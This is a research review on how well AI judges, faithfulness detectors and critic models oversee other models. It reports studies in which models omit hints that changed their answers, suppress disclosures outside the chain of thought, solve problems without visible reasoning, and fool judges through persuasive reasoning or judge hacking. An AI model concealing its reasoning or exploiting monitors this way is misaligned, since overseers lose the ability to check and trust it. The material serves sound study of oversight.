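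*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can discriminate equally well and still need different remedies because their criteria differ. A judge that is only too lenient should be easier to fix than one that cannot tell right from wrong, since a developer could require more evidence before it accepts an answer. These judges would need a drastic fix, because even if only "definitely correct" counted as acceptance, they would still have accepted 41% of the wrong answers that came with a plain explanation.

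Changing the judges' instructions helped only some models. Ten judges rejected an average of 40.2% of wrong answers when the answers came without explanations, and 24.4% when they came with persuasive ones. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the rate with explanations to 30.4%, but most of the gain came from two small Gemma models, which also rejected many more right answers. The other eight gained about two points on average. Telling judges to work out their own answer first raised the average to 27.5%, and warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them added less than one point.

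### Judges that could have known better

The main questions were hard for these judges, which answered only 52% correctly on their own. A judge that does not know the answer has some reason to be influenced by an explanation, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions, each with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and about 77% when they saw a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly but still rejected about 6 percentage points fewer wrong answers with persuasive explanations. The effect is roughly half as large as on the hard questions, so knowing the answer partly protects a judge.

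Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, describe a similar gap between what a model can see and how it judges. They had models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park, which the image did not reveal. One answer gave no name, and the other gave one and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, the model responded that it could not tell the name, but as a judge it chose the answer that gave one. The researchers call this a bias towards informativeness, meaning detail beyond a minimal reply. The bias remained large when they made the two answers equal in length.

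Removing the image changed the accuracy of these judges by at most about four points. On one of the two benchmarks, the preferred answer was also the more informative one in 68% of cases, so a judge could do fairly well from the text alone, and the small change doesn't show that the judges ignored the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, which indicates that the judges did use the image, although the explanation could outweigh it.

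An explanation that points to a place in the image can make judges even less likely to reject a wrong answer. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation and 57.5% when given a plain one. They rejected only 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The box shows that the object exists, but this is no evidence that it answers the question.

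### Long chains of reasoning

The explanations in these experiments were only 80 to 100 words long. Reasoning models write much more, which gives the judge more chances to find a mistake. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared text-only judges that saw just an answer with judges that also saw the full reasoning. They used 500 questions from each of several datasets, including the factual question set Natural Questions. The judge had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection here may mean only that the judge had doubts.

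Weak judges accepted many more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning can stay coherent after an early error. For example, a model asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account of a fan named Amanda Kessel who took part in the video. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly. Each later sentence fits the one before, so a judge without the relevant facts has no inconsistency to detect.

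Stronger judges often became more selective when shown the same reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that these judges can partly use it as evidence, and their accuracy on the factual questions sometimes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% on answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. But 77% of those answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more of them. The judges look less impressive when correct and wrong answers are considered separately. The table shows each figure without and then with the reasoning, and the last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas above.

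| Source of the answers | Judge | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 74% → 98% | 23% → 91% | 1.39 → 0.79 | +0.05 → −1.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.59 → 0.42 | −0.10 → −0.55 |

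When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude mainly became stricter. It accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones. Its discriminability fell slightly, though the drop may be noise because only 116 of the answers were right.

Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, misled even the strong judges. Claude accepted 63% of DeepSeek's wrong answers after reading the reasoning, up from 12%, and GPT-4o accepted 87%, up from 17%. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was more plausible and better structured, though they did not test this directly. Discriminability also collapsed, so the judges became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more lenient. This differs from the average result for image judges, perhaps because the strong judges were very good at assessing DeepSeek's answers without the reasoning, so their discriminability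 had further to fall.

In mathematics, a judge can in principle check every step, but weak judges did little better. On a balanced set of competition problems, Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 61 with it. GPT-4o's count rose from 1 to 6. On the easier GSM8K problems, 94% of the answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly all of them. Adding the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also raised the number of wrong answers the model accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30.

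Another test suggests that judges respond to how smoothly a text reads. The researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted just 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were correct. The judges in this study gave their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them more dependent on such cues. Reasoning judges also have weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that other judges also overrate.

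### When the evidence is easy to check

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's written reasoning can lead judges to pass web tasks that the agent failed, and concludes that judges must check the agent's claims against observable evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could easily find such evidence. Five models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which had to meet several requirements, such as price and service. Each bad recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the judges could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The judges' instructions also stated that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

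Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. In the most detailed version, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed. The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, and in 98% of those cases they named the right requirement. But the longer accounts made some judges reject more good recommendations, and the most susceptible judge went from wrongly rejecting 58% of them to 96%.

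A longer account makes more claims, so a judge that tries to confirm each one has more chances to fail. Judges often could not tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling the reviews removed much, but not all, of the excess suspicion. Three open models accounted for most of the effect, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed their verdicts. The planted errors were simple, and a judge only had to find the relevant review to catch them. A flaw in a long proof is much harder to locate, and these results do not show that judges would find it as reliably.

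## Detecting reasoning that does not reflect how the answer was produced

A rationale can be unfaithful even if every claim in it is true, so checking each claim against a source, as the judges of restaurant recommendations could do with customer reviews, isn't enough. Researchers who test detectors of unfaithful reasoning therefore can't take their labels from an answer key. Some add a hint to the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions it, while others ask experts to mark rationales that look constructed after the fact.

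### A hint and a changed answer

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses hints to build one of its sets of labels. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, worked through a multiple-choice algebra problem and wrongly chose E. When the researchers asked again and added that they thought the answer was B, which was correct, the model chose B. It derived B in steps that followed from one another and didn't mention the remark, so someone who read only the second rationale would have had no reason to doubt it.

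The researchers labelled a rationale as hint-induced if the model's first answer was wrong, its second answer matched the hint and the rationale never mentioned the hint. If the model wrote that it was following the user's suggestion, they treated this as honest deference and excluded the case.

This procedure shows that the answer changed when the hint was present and that the rationale omitted the hint. It is weaker evidence that the hint caused the change in any particular case, because models sample their answers at random. When the researchers asked the same problems again without a hint, the model got 59% of them right. It still failed on only 25 to 29% of them after two further attempts. In many cases, the model could have reached the hinted answer without the hint. Researchers could allow for this over a large set of questions by measuring how often answers move to the same option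 between two runs without a hint.

Even if the hint caused the change, the written derivation may still have helped produce the answer. The hint may have prompted the model to try another approach, which then worked. Angdembay and colleagues cite evidence that hints can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions them, so they don't conclude that the model settled on the answer first and wrote the steps to fit.

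A rationale that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. The test also requires an influence that the researchers know about and can remove. A developer can therefore use it to audit a model, but not to check a single rationale from ordinary use, where nobody knows which part of the prompt influenced the answer.

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. As Young recounts, they gave models difficult reasoning tasks with biasing features in the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the features.

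### How often reasoning models acknowledge hints

Current reasoning models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Some hints came from a user who suggested an answer, and others appeared in metadata or in what looked like grading code. When a hint changed the answer, the share of rationales that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study of the same six kinds of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's results, a model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

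How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often a model discloses one kind of hint is therefore a poor guide to how often it would disclose another.

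Models often acknowledge the hint only in the chain of thought. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in the answer. The answer may also just be a short summary that leaves out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will miss most of the disclosures.

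These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of a user's suggestion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If such labels were used to train or score a detector, the results would also depend on which method produced the labels.

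### What the detectors measure

The simplest detector is a model that reads the rationale. It can flag a confident conclusion drawn from weak premises, or a mention of the hint. It has little evidence to use when the rationale is coherent and omits what influenced the answer, as in the derivation of B.

Counterfactual tests change the rationale and check whether the answer changes too. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several of them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where they cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. In early answering, for example, a researcher might stop a six-step rationale after the second step and ask for the answer. If the model gives the same answer as it does after all six steps, the last four made no difference to it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably between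 tasks. According to AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?*, this work also found that reasoning was more faithful in smaller models and on harder tasks, perhaps because the models needed it more.

Early answering, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes, can wrongly flag reasoning on easy questions. A model may be able to answer correctly before it writes anything and then accurately explain why the answer is right. The answer would not depend on the explanation, but a reader would probably not call the explanation misleading. The test can also miss misleading reasoning, because an answer can depend on every step of a rationale that omits a hint the model used.

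Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Perplexity measures how predictable the rationale is to a model, which may reveal little about whether the rationale produced the answer. A more direct score removes one step at a time and measures how far the probability of the final answer moves. For a rationale *R* with *T* steps and a final answer *a*, Angdembay and colleagues give the score as:

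(1/*T*) Σ |*P*(*a* | *R*) − *P*(*a* | *R* without step *i*)|

The sum runs over all the steps, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful rationale. Suppose a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.90 after three steps. If it solved the problem itself, removing each step in turn might leave probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.87, an average change of 0.06, because it can work out the missing step. If it wrote the steps to reach a suggested answer that it could not derive alone, the removals might leave 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, an average change of 0.40. The score would then rank the rationalisation as more faithful than the model's own solution.

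The last kind of detector is an activation classifier, like the probe that Wen and colleagues tried. Researchers train it on labeled rationales, using the numbers that a model computes as it processes the text. It could find evidence that is missing from the text, but it needs access to the model's weights, and a signal in the activations need not match what the text expresses. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), Ananthula and Kumarappan trained small models so that a classifier could read a checking program's output from their activations. On a code-explanation task, the classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, yet the models' fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms.

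### Weak detection on wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues tested several of these detectors on FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark of rationales that experts labelled faithful or unfaithful. The 1,303 rationales in their main analysis came from four models and covered algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful rationale as more unfaithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

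| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, with its direction reversed | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether each step follows from the earlier text | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the text | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The first row covers only the two open models. The researchers reversed the score's direction because it did worse than chance when used as intended. Among correct answers, the score averaged 0.230 on rationales that experts called faithful and 0.405 on those they called unfaithful. This fits the idea that a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step.

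On wrong answers, none of the scores computed by formula or by a small text classifier did detectably better than chance, although the data don't rule out a modest effect. GPT-4o-mini, which read the question, the options and the full rationale but not the answer key, did better but was still much less accurate than on right answers. Its score on wrong answers was only 0.60 to 0.66 for each of the four models.

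Much of the detectors' apparent success on the full benchmark may come from recognising wrong answers. The experts called 45% of the rationales for wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those for right answers. Someone with the answer key who flagged every wrong answer would score about 0.70, which beats all the formula-based detectors but not the model judge.

These results depend on what the benchmark's labels mean, which was in doubt. The benchmark sorts rationales into four coded groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is faithful. Its documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that detection fails on right answers. Angdembay and colleagues established the correct reading by comparing the stored answers with the answer key, reproducing the accuracy that the benchmark reports for each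 model, and checking the released scores for consistency. Someone else reported the mismatch publicly on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July.

A second doubt is that the experts probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have made them readier to call the reasoning unfaithful. The researchers reply that the pattern persists when they use a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness instead of the four codes. But if the same experts supplied that label, knowing which answers were wrong could have influenced it too. The hint experiment avoids this problem, and the step-removal score also pointed the wrong way there. However, all the rationales in that experiment ended in right answers, so it can't confirm that detection fails on rationales that end in wrong ones. The experts also couldn't see the computation behind an answer, so their labels record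 only which rationales look unfaithful to a careful reader.

Activation classifiers recovered some of the missing signal. One scored 0.67 on Llama's wrong answers. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with GPT-4o-mini's, so combining the two gave a modest improvement. This result rests on 144 rationales from one model. Classifiers trained on wrong answers did not work on right answers, and vice versa, which suggests that unfaithful reasoning may look different inside a model depending on whether the answer is right.

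The choice of training examples mattered just as much. A convenient way to produce unfaithful rationales is to give a model the correct answer and tell it to write a justification. Classifiers trained on these rationales could recognise them in all seven models tested, but did not generalise to the rationales that experts had labelled. Classifiers trained on the hint-induced cases did generalise to Llama's wrong answers, but not to Qwen's when the hints came from mathematics problems. A high score on deliberately produced rationales is therefore poor evidence that a detector would work on ordinary ones.

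### A comparison on two benchmarks

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of detectors on FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide. Each BonaFide question comes with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the evaluation keeps only rationales that end in that answer. A rationale is labelled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it omits the hint or credits the answer to an invented source.

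Their own method, VERITAS, follows a model's activations from layer to layer and from the start of a rationale to its end. It uses a projection to translate the activations into words the model is likely to produce. The researchers compare pairs of faithful and unfaithful rationales for the same question to find words that align more closely with the faithful ones. For a new rationale, they measure how strongly the activations align with those words at each point and how the alignment changes, then give these measurements to a simple classifier.

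Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful rationales and the share of unfaithful rationales that a detector classifies correctly. On BonaFide, where 87.5% of the rationales are unfaithful, a detector that flagged every rationale as unfaithful would score only 0.5. The table averages results across BonaFide and the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, and each column is labelled with the model that processed the rationales.

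| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.547 | 0.508 |
| Model reading the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Early answering | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| Information gain (probability-based) | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| Answer tracing (probability-based) | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Activation classifier, middle of the rationale | 0.623 | 0.627 |
| Activation classifier, end of the rationale | 0.637 | 0.644 |
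| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS beat the strongest alternative by more than nine points in both columns, but with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, it still missed or wrongly flagged about a quarter of rationales, averaged over the two classes. It did best on BonaFide (0.852 and 0.884) and worst on biomedical questions (0.641 and 0.621). When trained on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and applied unchanged to another, it kept 88 to 90% of its accuracy.

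The results are weaker evidence about the computation behind an answer than the method's name suggests. Ten models wrote the BonaFide rationales and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues fed all the rationales to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and read the activations there. For most rationales, VERITAS therefore measures how one model processes another's text. Any signal it finds must be present in the question and the rationale, though readers might miss it. On BonaFide, where the label depends on whether the rationale mentions the hint, part of that signal could be the mention itself.

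The text-reading baseline was also probably weak. Its scores differ between the two columns even though the rationales are the same, which suggests that the small model named in each column was the judge. GPT-4o-mini did much better in Angdembay and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different measures. A fair test of whether activations add anything would compare VERITAS with a strong judge, separately for right and wrong answers.

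### Broken steps and unexpected answers

A model judge may still be able to check whether a rationale holds together. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step correct, and replaced one intermediate step in each with a plausible rewrite that did not follow from the earlier steps. They call this a test of causal faithfulness, but they use "causal" to mean that a step follows logically. The test does not show whether a step helped to produce the answer, so it is closer to finding errors in a solution.

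Three judges flagged 83 to 95% of the broken steps when they were given one target step and the steps before it. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged the most, but it also flagged 30% of the sound steps, compared with 10% for o4-mini. The judges did worse when they had to search a whole solution. They reported an error in 88 to 94% of the altered solutions but identified the broken step in only 56 to 68%, and they reported errors in 40 to 55% of the sound solutions.

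Missing steps were even harder to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The average rating stayed around 3. A judge that can infer the missing steps may fail to detect that they are absent, so a rationale that omits its decisive step can pass as complete.

Even a sound and complete rationale may not predict what the model does next. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answer departs from its reasoning. They sampled chains of thought from two open reasoning models, kept those whose draft code passed a set of security rules, and calculated the chance that the final code would pass the same rules.

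Their method explores the possible answers as a branching tree. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each finished one. Suppose the answers found to be secure have a combined probability of 0.55, those found insecure have 0.15, and the remaining 0.30 is unexplored. The chance of a secure answer is then between 0.55 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a case risky when the upper limit falls below 0.90, so this case would count as risky without further exploration.

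In the coding task, a case counted as risky if the chance of an insecure answer exceeded 10%. By that measure, 22% of cases with safe-looking drafts were risky for one model and 49% for the other, though the experiment used only ten coding prompts. When the task was to avoid toxic text, only 3.0% and 5.8% of the chains that decided to refuse led to risky answers. For code, at least, a monitor that approves an action after reading only the reasoning could miss a substantial risk. Checking the final program as well could reduce that risk.

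### Reasoning that is never written down

All of these detectors need a written rationale, and models are becoming less dependent on writing one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitoring written reasoning might work for the most dangerous tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have to use written text as working memory for sufficiently long chains of reasoning. The protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without that memory.

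The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured this in pre-release tests of models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* by 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

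Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

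The trend is likely to continue, because it seems to come partly from ordinary progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning more accurate text prediction. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve. If a model can solve a problem without written steps and explain it afterwards, early answering may show that the explanation was unnecessary, but it cannot recover the reasoning the model used.

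## Critic models that point to the flawed step

Even if a rationale reveals little about how a model reached its answer, a reader can still check whether the argument holds up. A critique helps more than a verifier's score because it identifies a suspected flaw, while a score of 0.2 doesn't show where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) includes an example in which a user wanted a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT wrote code that checked whether the file's path started with those characters. The critique included the check and a warning that a directory with a similar name would pass it. A reader who had missed the problem can confirm it in seconds by thinking of "/safedir-old".

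Critic models are useful to the extent that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. But a critique is also persuasive text that can be wrong.

### From summaries to code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. The researchers then asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages, with or without eight suggestions from the model. People with suggestions listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people without suggestions.

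A longer list could just mean that people had accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and record what it was. Others found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without suggestions and 45% of the time with them. The writers also judged the other complaints and considered a similar share valid, 71% with suggestions and 73% without. The suggestions therefore uncovered real problems, though people who had them still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

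The models may also have left some flaws unmentioned. Saunders and colleagues compared each model's written critiques with its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary had a flaw. They found no clear sign that the critiques were catching up with the verdicts as models got larger, and concluded that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. People who rate critiques of ordinary code have trouble telling whether an obscure complaint is right, or what a critique has missed, so the researchers paid contractors to plant bugs. The contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which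 made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems and whether it contained invented or trivial ones. CriticGPT's reward model learned from the overall ratings.

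CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's natural errors. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because most of the training used planted bugs. However, a person had already caught the natural errors, so they tended to be easier to spot.

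Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

If one critique has a score of 2.0 and two criticised passages, and another has a score of 1.4 and five, a bonus of 0.1 per passage ranks the first higher, 2.2 to 1.9. A bonus of 0.3 ranks the second higher, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues do not know which bonus would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than the model alone could with any bonus. They were about as thorough as the model and invented fewer problems, but more than contractors working without it.

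The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some critiques may have persuaded the second rater to give an undeservedly low rating.

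McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted ratings would write better code. They also used short programs, and a bug spread over many lines may be hard to point to. They suspected that a single critique is weaker than an exchange such as a debate.

### Naming the right flaw

A judge can reject an incorrect solution for a mistaken reason, and most experiments would count that as a success. This makes it hard to predict how a method will do on harder questions. If a critic makes invalid objections, but only to wrong answers, the judge's accuracy will seem good until the critic raises the same objections to right answers. To detect this, researchers need long solutions in which experts have marked the actual error, and long correct solutions that experts have checked.

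ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the location of any error. A model has to name the earliest wrong step. *FindTheFlaws* covers more subjects, including medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Some of its flaws are models' own mistakes, and others were planted. The researchers asked eight models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what the error was. Another model then compared this description with the expert's.

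The table gives the best model's result on each set. The verdict column gives the F1 score for correct solutions, one of the two scores averaged to get macro-F1.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Right flaw named | Comparison for naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% (three clinicians) |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
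| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Problems based on theorems | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
| Arguments about code, right verdict but wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

Half of the solutions to the science questions were correct, so a model that approved everything would have scored 0.67 on verdicts, which makes the reported result weaker than it looks. On the same questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the error. OpenAI's o3 also described more errors when it had the correct solution to compare against, so models missed some flaws that they could have explained. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

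The hardest set contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but get its errors wrong. For example, an argument might correctly conclude that the program fails but attribute the failure to a line that works. A critic makes the same kind of mistake when it invents a problem in a bad answer. Models and people often missed these mistakes, perhaps because the correct conclusion gave them no reason to be suspicious. The human experts also often disagreed, so part of the difficulty may be deciding what the flaw is.

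### Errors with nothing to point to

Some errors have no location because the rationale has left something out. Mittal and Arike's judges rarely noticed deleted steps in mathematical solutions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar weakness in people. They took 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had a model write a chain of reasoning that led to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. They left some chains intact and edited the others in one of three ways:

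- An omission removed an important premise or step.
- A contradiction made the chain conflict with itself.
- A hallucination added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text.

Each of 800 participants read one chain and answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They said yes for 69.0% of the chains with contradictions, 66.3% of those with hallucinations, 39.4% of those with omissions and 15.5% of the intact chains. In a 2026 revision of the paper, six models did the same task and also did worst on omissions. They caught 70 to 94% of contradictions, 50 to 88% of hallucinations and 30 to 68% of omissions.

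Park and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to spot than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to notice what is absent. Readers may also fill in a missing premise themselves because it seems too obvious to state. In some cases they may be right to, since a short argument isn't necessarily flawed. The question's wording probably lowered the figure too, because a participant could notice a gap without considering it a "factual or logical error".

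Missed omissions still affected how much people relied on the verdict. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant missed it and also reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other two types of error.

Asking the same model again helped very little. In a test with five attempts per chain, the model caught every contradiction on every attempt, but it caught only 42% of the omissions at least once. Changing the instructions helped much more. With a generic prompt, the model flagged 31% of omissions and 20% of intact chains. With a prompt that described the types of error, it flagged 79% of omissions and still only 20% of intact chains. With a prompt that asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the intact chains.

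Describing the errors made the model much better at telling flawed chains from intact ones, while asking only about omissions mostly made it more likely to report a flaw. Discriminability (*d′*), calculated from these figures, is 0.35 for the generic prompt, 1.65 for the one that described the errors and 1.28 for the one about omissions. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between catching omissions and raising false alarms, but that is true only of the change from the second prompt to the third.

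### Checking the critic's complaints

Training can encourage a critic to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its problems and give a score. The score was 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was

1 − |its score − the experts' score|,

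provided that it used the required format. Suppose experts gave a proof 0 because step 6 is invalid. A verifier that also gives 0 but blames step 2, which is fine, earns the full reward of 1.

To fix this, the researchers added a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts graded a sample of the first verifier's reports on whether the problems were real and justified the score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades, which also ran from 0 to 1, and multiplied the first verifier's reward by the predicted grade. If the meta-verifier gives the report 0 because step 2 is fine, the reward falls from 1 to 0.

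The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The reasons given for the verdicts apparently improved. But the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the first verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the gain could be judge hacking. Grades from experts would have been stronger evidence.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs and assess each one. The model's reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately reports the flaw receives 0.24, while one that declares the same proof correct receives nothing. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the model receives the full reward of 1 for declaring the proof correct. The verifier therefore has to keep improving as the proofs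 improve.

To create new training examples for the verifier, the researchers ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every complaint. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the harshest reports, the proof received the score those reports gave. If it upheld no complaints, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

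The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs. The model kept revising its proofs for the hardest problems until one passed 64 separate checks or the model had no attempts left.

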